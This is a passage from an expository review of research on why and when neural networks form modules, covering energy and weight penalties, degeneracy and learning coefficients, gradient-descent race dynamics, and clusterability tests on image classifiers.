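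They explain this with a counting argument. To find out that the first output ignores the second input, a network needs examples that lie close together and differ in that input. It needs at least D such neighbours to separate the effects of D inputs. But the chance that a random example falls in a given neighbourhood shrinks with every added dimension, so the number required is roughly proportional to

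D · (L/d)^D

where L is the range of each input and d is the width of a neighbourhood. If d is a quarter of L, going from four curves to eight multiplies the number of examples by 512.

A learner that knew in advance which output went with which input could learn every curve from the same examples, and the number needed would barely depend on D. The regulariser gives modular solutions a lower penalty but doesn't supply that knowledge. The argument assumes a learner that could fit any function, so networks with a bias towards simple functions might need less data on real tasks. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the regulariser alone would uncover modules in a task with dozens of independent parts.

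### Activity that can't fall below zero

Noise penalises activity indirectly. Another line of research starts from the facts that firing uses energy and that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under these two conditions the most economical neurons each carry a single variable. Suppose a neuron has to carry a mixture of two independent variables, each with an average of zero and a range from −a to a:

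z = m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + b

The bias b has to be large enough to keep z from ever becoming negative. Since the variables are independent, both terms will sometimes be at their lowest together, so b must be at least a(|m₁| + |m₂|). The energy cost is the average of z², which is the variance of z plus b², and

b² = a²(m₁² + m₂² + 2|m₁m₂|)

The last term is the extra energy used by mixing, and it is zero only if one of the two weights is zero. If the total variance of the neurons is fixed, so that silencing them can't save energy, the other energy terms are constant. The codes that use the least energy are then exactly those in which no neuron mixes variables.

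A second theorem covers networks that receive a suitable mixture of the variables instead of each one separately. The network must reproduce that mixture exactly, and its read-out weights must have a fixed sum of squares. Here too, each neuron encodes at most one of the hidden variables in the linear code with the least activity.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on rotated mixtures of six independent variables. The hidden neurons separated the variables when training combined non-negative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. The neurons stayed mixed when the researchers removed any one of the three, or replaced the activity penalty with one that encourages sparse activity.

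### The square and the diamond

The proof uses independence only to show that both variables will sometimes be at their lowest values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built their theory around this point in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. In their theory, modularity depends mainly on which combinations of values occur.

Consider two non-negative units that encode two variables, s₁ and s₂. Separate coding gives each unit one variable:

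z₁ = s₁ + b  and  z₂ = s₂ + b

Mixed coding rotates the pair by 45 degrees first:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b  and  z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b

In each case b is the smallest bias that keeps the units from going negative. Both codes have the same sum of squared weights, so which one is better depends only on their activity.

Suppose first that the pairs (s₁, s₂) are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Each variable has a variance of 1/3 and a minimum of −1, so a separate unit needs a bias of 1 and has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 1. A mixed unit has the same variance, but its total falls to −√2 at one corner of the square, so it needs a bias of √2 and has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 2.

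Now suppose the pairs fill only the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1. Each variable still ranges from −1 to 1, but when one is at an extreme, the other must be zero. The mixed total never falls below −1/√2, so its squared bias is only ½.

| | Square | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each unit, either code | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Squared bias, separate coding | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias, mixed coding | 2 | 1/2 |
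| Mean squared activity of both units, separate coding | 8/3 | 7/3 |
| Mean squared activity of both units, mixed coding | 14/3 | 4/3 |

Separate coding does better on the square, and mixed coding does better on the diamond. The diamond lacks the square's corners, where both variables take extreme values at once. The variables are uncorrelated in both cases, so a test for correlation wouldn't reveal the difference.

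### The exact condition

The theorem by Dorrell and colleagues covers linear autoencoders, networks that encode their inputs as hidden activations and then reconstruct the inputs from them:

z = W_in s + b_in  and  s = W_out z + b_out

The theorem covers networks with perfect reconstruction, nonnegative activations and more hidden units than variables. The optimal networks among these minimise the average of the summed squared activations plus λ times the sum of all squared weights. The data can be any finite set of examples. The square-and-diamond example has one hidden unit too few, but adding a third unit that is always zero makes the theorem apply to both codes without changing any of the costs.

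First subtract each variable's average. If a variable's lowest value is then further from zero than its highest, flip its sign. In the optimal network every hidden unit depends on at most one variable if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ w_j² (min s_j)²

for every list of weights w that mixes at least two variables. The minima run over the examples, the angle brackets stand for averages, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. (The published theorem demands the strict inequality for every w, but the two sides are equal when w has a single positive entry and zeros elsewhere, so only mixtures can be meant.)

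The inequality compares the activity cost of one mixed unit with that of separate units carrying the same signals. The left side is the squared bias of the mixed unit, plus the variance it gains or loses because the variables are correlated. The right side contains the squared biases of the separate units. If the inequality holds for every mixture, splitting a mixed unit always saves activity and never raises the minimum weight penalty. If it fails for some mixture, the network can save activity by moving a little of each variable's signal into a new unit with that mixture's weights, and to a first approximation the weight penalty doesn't change. The condition therefore doesn't depend on λ, the strength of the weight penalty.

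The condition for modularity also has a geometric form. The matrix F has diagonal entries (min s_j)² and off-diagonal entries −⟨s_j s_k⟩. If F is positive definite, the points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions). The optimal code is modular if and only if the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples, encloses this ellipsoid. If F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the set of points is unbounded, so the convex hull cannot enclose it and the optimal code is mixed.

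For both the square and the diamond, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. We could trim the square's corners until |s₁| + |s₂| was at most √2, removing about 17% of its area, and the circle would still fit. If we trimmed further, the circle would stick out and a mixed code would be better than a modular one. If all the corners are present, the optimal code is modular however the other examples are distributed, so even strongly dependent variables can end up in separate units.

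This result is much closer to a selection theorem for modularity than Nayebi's corollary about memory. It covers any finite dataset, defines modularity by what each unit depends on, and gives the exact conditions under which every optimal network is modular. Like most such results, it describes optimal networks and does not establish whether gradient descent finds them.

Because the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, it is also very sensitive to rare examples. In one simulation, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single data point, and the optimal code changed from modular to mixed. A network that tolerates small errors can ignore such points. When one of four corners made up only 1% of the data and the penalty for errors was low enough, the code became mixed even though all four corners were present.

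### Neurons that can switch off

Both sets of theorems assume that activations are linear functions of the variables. ReLU neurons can also avoid negative activity without biases. A network can use one neuron that carries the mixture u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 when u is positive and another that carries −u when u is negative, and it can treat v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 in the same way. The squared activations of these four neurons add up to u² + v², which averages 2/3 over the square. For the best linear code with the same sum of squared read-out weights, the average is 4/3.

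Whittington and colleagues give this example in a correction to their paper, whose second theorem originally omitted the assumption of linearity. The theorem is false without it, because this code needs very little activity and yet every neuron in it is mixed.

When neurons can switch off, mixing and separate coding do equally well in this example. Splitting s₁ and s₂ themselves into positive and negative parts also gives an activity penalty of 2/3, with the same weight penalties, and so does every code at an angle in between. In this case, therefore, an activity penalty doesn't favour modules in a ReLU network.

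ReLU networks have nevertheless behaved as the theory predicts. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on images with a single lit pixel to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, different hidden neurons encoded region and position when all combinations of the two occurred. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made the neurons increasingly mix the two variables, but removing combinations along the diagonal didn't. Without the penalties, the hidden layer didn't separate the variables even when they were independent.

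In deep networks, the separation may also be limited to the later layers. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on mixtures of independent variables. Every layer separated the variables when the mixtures were linear, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed the inputs. Their theory applies most directly to the last hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of it.

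Dorrell and colleagues extended the theory to linear recurrent networks that have to produce two regular oscillations. They proved that the optimal network mixes the two if one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. For example, cos(2t) is always 1 when cos(t) is −1, so the two are never at their lowest together. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the oscillations come arbitrarily close to every combination of values and the optimal network separates them.

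They used the same reasoning to explain why grid cells' map of space warped towards rewards in recordings by Boccara and colleagues but stayed purely spatial in recordings by Butler and colleagues. Rewards were more likely in some places than in others in both experiments, so whether position and reward were independent can't explain the difference. But only Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, which ruled out some combinations of position and reward. In simulations of the experiments, networks kept position and reward in separate neurons until every room had fixed reward sites.

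Missing variables can also make modular networks look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded just one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the neurons that tracked the third respond to both.

### What ordinary training already has

ReLU neurons and penalties on squared weights are both common in machine learning, so ordinary training often includes two of the three constraints that Whittington and colleagues combined. A penalty on activity is less common, and both they and Dorrell and colleagues found mixed neurons without the full set of constraints. Activity-dependent noise and the weighted-activity regulariser also have to be added to ordinary training. The random batches in ordinary gradient descent also introduce noise, but the calculation for noisy neurons doesn't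 cover that kind. Among standard methods, dropout comes closest to supplying the missing pressure on activity, since it acts like multiplicative noise.

Even with a penalty on activity, whether neurons specialise would still depend heavily on the data. For many pairs of real variables, some combinations of extreme values don't occur. Heavy snow doesn't fall on hot days, for instance. If a linear network had to encode temperature and snowfall, the theory could well predict mixed neurons, which respond to both, even though a person would consider the two variables separate.

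## Flat minima and the dynamics of gradient descent

Gradient descent might favour modules even without noisy neurons or a penalty on activity. One possible reason is that modular solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, which would make them easier to find. The argument for this is detailed but unproved. Another possible reason is that networks learn some kinds of structure faster than others, an idea that has led to exact results about very simple networks.

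### Bowls, valleys and crosses

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. A flat minimum, which Wentworth called a broad optimum, is one where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. For a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, the table compares three possible loss functions by the share of all settings whose loss is below a given level.

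| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Share below 0.0001 | Share below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (a bowl) | One point | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| w₁² (a valley) | A line | 1% | 0.1% |
| w₁²w₂² (a cross) | Two crossing lines | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Randomly chosen weights are more than a hundred times as likely to give a loss below 0.0001 in the valley as in the bowl. This is the basic reason to expect training to find flat minima more often than sharp ones.

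The valley and the cross are examples of degeneracy, which means that the parameters can change in some directions without changing the network's behaviour. In the valley, w₂ can take any value without affecting the loss. At the centre of the cross, either weight can change on its own without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The curvature there is zero in every direction, so anyone who looked only at curvature would wrongly conclude that neither weight matters.

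The learning coefficient, λ, avoids this mistake by measuring how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as we lower the limit on the loss, ε. If V(ε) is the volume of the region, then

λ = lim (ε → 0) ε · d log V(ε)/dε

and V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The coefficient is 1 for the bowl and ½ for both the valley and the cross. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call twice this coefficient the effective parameter count. The count is 2 for the bowl and 1 for the other two. If both weights in the cross could change freely at the same time, its count would be 0, so the interference between its two free directions costs one effective parameter.

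### From volume to probability

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts by assigning a probability to every setting of the weights. After seeing n examples, it has multiplied each probability by a factor proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples.

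To find the probability of a whole region around a minimum, we add up the settings in it. The only settings that contribute much are those whose loss exceeds the minimum, L₀, by no more than about 1/n, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ). The region's total is therefore about e^(−nL₀) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n

The learner ends up in the region with the lowest free energy. If two regions have the same loss but one has a coefficient λ that is lower by 1, the learner is about a thousand times as likely to be in that region after a thousand examples. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between statistical models, uses the same formula with half the number of parameters in place of λ.

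With more data, differences in loss matter more relative to differences in the coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower coefficient removes about 35, so its free energy is lower overall. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 and the lower coefficient removes only about 46, so the more accurate solution has the lower free energy.

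Gradient descent takes a single path from one starting point rather than following Bayes' rule, so how often it finds a solution depends on how many starting points lead there. Flatter minima may well have more such starting points, but the number needn't match the volume of the low-loss region. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the theory applies straightforwardly only to the best possible solution, and that real networks have often not reached a minimum at all.

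To deal with this, they measure how far a network's outputs move from its original outputs instead of measuring the training loss, which makes the trained network a minimum by definition. They also count all parameter settings that keep this change within a small cutoff, ε, so that slight noise doesn't count as a difference in behaviour. How to choose the cutoff is still an open problem.

### Why modules might leave more freedom

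Bushnaq and colleagues use these ideas to argue, as Wentworth did with his counting argument, that training should favour modular networks. Their argument needs the following premises:

1. Training tends to find solutions with a low learning coefficient.
2. If two modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one can't affect whether a direction in the other is free. The free directions inside the modules therefore add up.
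3. If one module sends signals to the other, a free direction that changes those signals may no longer be free once the other module's weights change. Every such signal is an extra constraint on the directions that are certain to stay free.
4. Free directions that involve the connections between modules don't cancel the modular network's advantage.
5. The task has modular solutions with low loss.

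The first premise is taken from a result about a different kind of learner. The second follows from a calculation, as long as the connections between the modules stay at zero. The third describes only the directions that are guaranteed not to interfere, and a network whose parts interact may have others. Nobody has proved the last two premises for real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues call the argument heuristic and claim only that modularity goes with a lower effective parameter count, all else being equal. They acknowledge that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous, and that the solution with the lowest loss and the fewest effective parameters may typically not be modular.

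The copying and rotating networks show that the fourth premise can fail. Both networks have eight possible weights. In the copying network, each of the two chains has one free direction, because we can double its first weight and halve its second. We can also add a small connection from the first input to the second hidden unit and cancel its effect in the next layer, and do the same from the second input to the first hidden unit. These connections add two more free directions, for a total of four.

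The rotating network also has an effective parameter count of four, since we can insert any reversible mixing between the two layers of either network and undo it afterwards. Degeneracy therefore gives no reason to expect the modular network, which fits the earlier proof that gradient descent is not biased towards either.

Some degeneracy works against a division of labour, because a layer gains it by performing fewer distinct operations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that ReLU neurons can exchange signals more freely if they switch on for exactly the same inputs. Under suitable conditions, a group of s such neurons has s² free directions. Ten neurons that all switch on together therefore have 100, while two groups of five with different patterns have 50 in total.

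### A measure that adds logarithms

The same argument leads to a way of finding modules. A strong connection between two modules restricts their free directions more than a weak one, and a connection weaker than √ε has no noticeable effect. Between √ε and 1, a connection of strength w removes about

(1 − 2 log w / log ε) · γ

free directions, where γ is the number removed by a connection of strength 1. If ε is 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 removes half of γ. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore do as much to join two modules as one of strength 1, although their strengths add up to only 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues propose dividing a network so that the sum of the logarithms of w/√ε between modules is as small as possible. The formula assumes that the connections restrict the modules independently, which they consider unlikely in practice.

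Taken literally, this rule would put the whole network into one module, as would minimising the connections between groups. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, avoided the problem by using the logarithms as edge strengths and searching for the division with the highest Q. They also replaced the neurons with new directions in activation space. They dropped directions that barely varied or didn't affect the next layer, and chose the rest in the hope of making interactions sparse.

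They tested the method on five small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, and the calculations for different frequencies shouldn't interact much. In one of the five, the modules mostly matched the frequencies, but the researchers had chosen it as the clearest example and adjusted a setting of the search. The results for the other four were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the search worked "sometimes but not reliably".

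They found no evidence of modules in two language models, GPT-2 small and a smaller model trained on children's stories. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between directions in adjacent layers before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The remaining interactions were still too dense to interpret. The researchers suspect their method failed because it allows no more features than there are dimensions in a layer. If the models use superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons, the method could miss modules that exist.

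Even a reliable search for modules wouldn't show that degeneracy produced them. A direct test would take modular and non-modular solutions that perform equally well, estimate their learning coefficients and check which ones training reaches more often.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses degeneracy differently, to find components of a network's weights that researchers can remove on some inputs without affecting the output. Such a component is a degenerate direction for those inputs, even if removing it would change the output on others. The method suits networks whose parts share neurons, because a component can include weights from all over the network.

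### Pathways in a race

The volume argument does not account for the path that training takes. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived that path exactly for a class of simplified networks. The neurons are linear, but gates switch neurons or connections on and off for each input, so the network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions. The researchers set the gates by hand, and training adjusts only the weights.

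In the main task, the network has M input ports and M output ports. Each example arrives at one input port, and the network has to send the answer to a specified output port. The same rule determines the answer for all M² pairs of input and output ports. The network could use a separate pathway for each pair, or it could translate every input into a common internal code, apply one shared hidden layer and translate the result for the output port. Both designs can fit the training data perfectly.

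Gradient descent learns the shared design faster because a weight that serves more routes gets useful corrections from more examples. If there are M ports on each side, P routes share a hidden pathway, and training covers every route, the equations for the input and output layers contain the factor √P/M², and the equation for the hidden layer contains P/M². With ten ports on each side, both factors are 0.01 when each route has its own pathway. When all 100 routes share one pathway, the factor is 0.1 for the input and output layers and 1 for the hidden layer.

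When one network contains both kinds of pathway, they all learn from the same remaining error, so once the shared pathway has removed most of it, the others have little left to learn.

The advantage depends on how many routes the training data covers. In simulations with ten ports on each side, shared pathways won reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes, and the network could then handle routes it had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed images, using 10,000 routes for handwritten digits and 1,600 for small photographs. The starting weights also had to be small. With large starting weights, the network relied mostly on its initial random features, and it learned the routes in the training data but failed on the rest.

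So gradient descent can favour one internal design over another when both fit the training data perfectly, even without a penalty that steers it there. Here it favours reuse, which is only one aspect of modularity. A single hidden layer that serves every route avoids duplication, but the gates set the boundary between that layer and the ports' own layers. Saxe and colleagues leave the question of how a network could find good gates to future research. In one small nonlinear task, a gated network learned in almost the same way as an ordinary ReLU network, so the theory may apply more widely, but they had to choose suitable gates there too.

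### When linear modules specialise

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied linear networks without gates. They used tasks where part of the data has a simple structure that a network could learn separately. In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The network receives an object's three features and its number. It has to produce some actions that depend only on the features, and a memorised behaviour unique to the object.

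If a network learned the actions from the features alone, four randomly chosen objects would be enough for it to generalise in 91% of cases. A network that relied on the objects' numbers would need to see all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that a fully connected linear network never completely separates the two parts of the task, for any dataset of this kind. Starting from small random weights, the network learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. The colour red, for instance, always occurs with the numbers of the red objects, so the network learns the colour and the numbers as a single pattern. By their equations, if every object has one number, coded as a single 1 among zeros, the numbers end up supplying one-ninth of the signal for each action. In one of their simulations, the input repeats the number three times, and the share is three-elevenths.

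Under the theorem, any dependence on the numbers, however small, counts as a failure. With ten features and 1,024 objects, the numbers would supply only about 0.1% of the signal, so a network could come very close to perfect separation even though the theorem rules it out.

Separate modules help only if the designer divides the task correctly. When Jarvis and colleagues gave each type of output its own hidden layer, the module for actions still relied on the objects' numbers. It specialised completely only when they also removed the numbers from its input. They compare this with a module that is supposed to recognise red but may learn to look for Ferraris, because many of the red things in its training pictures carry a Ferrari logo.

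The researchers also tested the idea on a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits in a row. One set of outputs identified each digit, and another had a separate label for each whole number from 0 to 999. In a single network, the error on the individual digits couldn't fall fully until the network had also learned the whole-number labels, and neither set of outputs generalised well. A network that the researchers had again divided themselves, this time into two separate streams, did much better on the individual digits, including in new images.

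Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks discover such divisions. They built target functions from pieces that each took only a few inputs, and trained networks on the inputs and outputs alone. Fully connected networks used their training data much less efficiently than networks whose wiring matched the hidden structure. A method that learns which neurons to connect reduced the average error across a range of training-set sizes by 20% for a tree-like target and by 56% for independent modules. It did worse than the fully connected network when the target was a single function of many inputs.

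The gap was larger for independent modules, even though that is where a tendency of gradient descent to find modules should have helped the fully connected networks most. Intermediate steps of the target calculation were also harder to read from their hidden layers. These networks may still have had some modular structure, but less than would have been useful.

### The same picture, drawn differently

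*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most visible evidence against a natural tendency towards modules. It compares networks trained by gradient descent with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Each network draws only one picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

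Picbreeder's algorithm added neurons and connections over the generations, so its networks started small and grew into irregular shapes. To make the comparison fairer, Kumar and colleagues converted them into ordinary layered networks that performed exactly the same calculations. They then used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce the same pictures, such as a skull. Because the networks are small and have few inputs, each neuron's response to every possible input can be shown as a picture, which let the researchers see how each network built up its final image.

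The evolved and trained networks produced the same output but had very different hidden neurons. The trained networks had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected parts, and "entangled" means that concepts which should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing the weights for hair colour might also alter the leaves in the background. The evolved networks came much closer to having one part for each concept. Varying their individual weights also produced much more meaningful variations of the picture.

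The comparison shows that a network can do the task without being disorganised, but it doesn't show that gradient descent causes the disorder, because the two groups also differed in how their networks grew and in whether they had a fixed target. Picbreeder's users changed their minds about what they wanted, whereas the trained networks had to match one picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues explicitly avoid blaming gradient descent in general. They expect evolution towards a single fixed goal to produce similar disorder, and think gradient descent might produce less of it in a more open-ended search.

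The fractures may be consistent with the race between pathways, because shared machinery wins that race only when many tasks can use it and training covers enough of them. Learning a single picture may provide too little pressure to share. The networks also never have to generalise, because the picture contains the right answer for every input they will receive. A language model has to answer questions that aren't in its training data, so it may benefit more from sharing. Kumar and colleagues present the danger to large models as a hypothesis.

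*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) takes up the hypothesis and describes the problem in causal terms. Two networks can give the same outputs on all the data but respond differently to interventions on their internal parts. The copying and rotating networks are a small example. On this view, performance on ordinary data can't reveal a fractured representation, so researchers have to intervene inside the network to find one.

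## Clusters in the weights of trained image networks

Image classifiers have to label pictures they have never seen, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained their networks to draw a single picture. Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Stephen Casper and their colleagues looked for modules in image classifiers, first by examining the weights alone and later by examining what groups of neurons do.

### Four clusters and 320 shuffles

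The first of their papers, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, studied fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each network classified small greyscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) or CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles, originally in colour). After ordinary training, the researchers kept training the networks while pruning them, removing weak connections until 10% were left. They pruned because pressure to use fewer connections plausibly produces modules in living things.

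They then divided each network into four clusters and compared its normalised cut (n-cut) with those of 320 versions with shuffled weights. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothes had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version, as did seven of the ten trained on digits. Only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did, and five had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffled versions. When trained with dropout, 29 of the 30 networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of new pictures correctly, but this can't explain why they clustered poorly without dropout, because they were no more accurate with it.

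Even so, the n-cut supports the paper's description of these networks as rather monolithic. In the digit networks trained without dropout, an average of 50% of a cluster's connection strength led to other clusters (the n-cut divided by the number of clusters), compared with 51% in their shuffled versions and about 57 to 61% in untrained networks. The share was still 46% in the networks trained with dropout, which were more modular.

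### Pruning, dropout and penalties on weights

Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with twelve clusters, 50 shuffled versions and more ways of training. The table gives their results for the digit networks, with each n-cut converted to the share of connection strength that leaves a cluster. Each row is an average over five networks. For untrained networks, the share is between 85% and 87%.

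| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled versions | Networks that beat all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 75.5% | 54.2% | 0 of 5 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 80.3% | 78.2% | 1 of 5 |
| Ordinary, then pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights, then pruning | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |
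| Penalty on squared weights, then pruning | 69.5% | 71.7% | 3 of 5 |

Pruning made an ordinary network look more modular by lowering the share from 83.5% to 74.0%. Most of this drop came from having fewer connections, since the share in the shuffled versions fell almost as much. The arrangement of the weights accounts only for the gap between trained and shuffled networks, which was 1.2 percentage points before pruning and 2.5 after.

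In pruned networks, dropout widened the gap to 7.5 points. This is surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, which should spread its connections more widely. Lange and colleagues suspected that groups of near-duplicate neurons caused dropout's high Q scores, and such groups may explain this result too. Duplicates have similar connections, so a clustering algorithm tends to put them together.

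With the penalty on absolute weights, the digit networks were barely more clusterable after pruning than before training, although the same penalty made every optimal network modular in the copying task. The penalty leaves a few strong weights among many that are close to zero. Scattering those few at random probably creates many small groups with hardly any links between them. A trained network can't split up this way, because classifying a digit requires unbroken paths from the pixels to the answer.

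Filan and colleagues also checked whether pruning mattered only because of which connections it left. They shuffled the weights among the surviving connections, which kept the wiring pattern the same. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained networks, so both the choice of surviving connections and their strengths contributed to the clusterability.

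### Convolutional and published networks

The results were much less consistent in convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained small ones, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, on images of digits and clothes. None of the 40 pruned networks was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions. Without pruning, networks trained on digits with a penalty on squared weights were much more clustered than their shuffled versions, with 67% of connection strength leaving a cluster compared with 85%. Pruning reversed this difference, to 90% compared with 81%, whereas it had the opposite effect on the fully connected networks.

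They also trained a deeper design from the VGG family of image networks on CIFAR-10, this time in colour. Nine of the ten networks both trained with dropout and pruned beat every shuffled version, but only one of the other 40 did. Dropout was standard for this design but pruning was not, so networks trained in the usual way mostly failed the test.

Larger networks showed clearer clustering. Filan and colleagues tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and published in 2015 and 2016. They had one copy of each network, which they compared with 100 versions whose weights had been shuffled.

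| Published network | Trained network | Shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Five of the six networks were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and Inception-V3 was more clusterable than 99. Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 have by far the highest clusterability scores in the study, but their shuffled versions score almost as high, so nearly all of this clusterability comes from the layout that the engineers chose. Inception-V3 was built with branches. Depth probably matters too, because in a network with dozens of layers, a cluster can be a run of neighbouring layers that connects to the rest of the network only at its two ends.

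The ResNet-50 result also shows that a highly significant difference can be small. The gap is half a percentage point, yet it amounts to dozens of standard deviations, because shuffling so many weights gives almost exactly the same n-cut every time. In a large network, even slight order in the weights is therefore enough to give a lower n-cut than every shuffled version. The test can establish that the weights are not arranged at random, but the size of the gap is a better guide to how modular the network is.

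### Clusters without sub-tasks

If clusters reflect a division of labour, tasks with separable parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on pictures of two digits squeezed side by side. In one task, the two digits were always the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, they could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to read each half separately. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 6.0 percentage points for the sums and 0.9 for the matching digits. With pictures of clothes, whose categories are also numbered, the gaps were 3.4 and 2.9 points respectively, so the difference between the tasks nearly vanished.

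The pruned networks beat their shuffled versions by a larger margin, nearly 11 points, on a task with many reusable parts. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials, all the possible sums of terms drawn from a set of nine, such as x², xy² and the constant 1. Each term appears in half of the polynomials, so it makes sense to compute the terms separately and then combine them.

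Other results don't fit this explanation. The researchers had guessed that different regions of a network might process different types of input. To test this, they trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If the guess was right, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind of picture alone, but their clusterability fell in between. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that brings this work together, describes the results on which datasets lead to clusters as "ambiguous" and "not predicted by any simple theory".

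Networks trained on random noise are the hardest case for the inference from clusters to sub-tasks. The pixels and labels were both random, so the networks could only get the labels right by memorising them. With 60,000 images, they learned nothing and became no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, even when trained fifty times as long as usual. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels, and after pruning each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. The average gap was 3.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for networks trained on real digits.

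Filan and colleagues concluded that clusters are a by-product of learning or memorising, not of gradient descent alone. That seems right, but the experiment also gives a reason not to infer much from the clusters, since they formed even with random labels, which have no meaningful parts for a network to discover. Many arrangements other than a division of labour would make a network more clustered than a random shuffle of its weights. For example, neurons that all take input from the same corner of a picture have strong connections to the same pixels, and could form a cluster even if each detected something different.

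### Disabling groups of neurons

Researchers have to run the network to find out whether its clusters do anything in particular. The 2020 paper describes a first attempt on one network, which was trained with dropout and pruning on images of clothes and divided into ten clusters. The researchers disabled the part of a cluster that lay in a single layer and measured how much accuracy fell. They counted a part as important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons and disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than disabling any of 100 random groups of the same size. A few parts met these criteria, but many were too small or made little difference.

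They then disabled important parts in pairs. If disabling an early part does serious damage on its own but adds almost nothing once a later part is disabled, the early part probably sends its information mainly through the later one. Otherwise, its loss would still disrupt the rest of the network. They used this reasoning to sketch which parts depended on which. Parts of one cluster seemed to pass information to each other, as one would hope to see in a module.

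Hod and colleagues tested this systematically on several kinds of image network. They looked for two signs of local specialisation, importance and coherence. A group of neurons is important if the network performs much worse without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. In their ideal case, where each sub-task belongs to exactly one group, every group would be both important and coherent.

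They clustered neurons in four ways. They measured the link between two neurons by either the weight connecting them or the squared correlation between their activity, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They used 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They always compared groups within a single layer, with 19 random groups of the same size as the control for each.

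The measure of importance was the fall in accuracy after disabling the group. For coherence, Hod and colleagues used three measures:

- The range of damage across classes. If disabling a group ruins the recognition of cats but not of ships, the group may specialise in cats.
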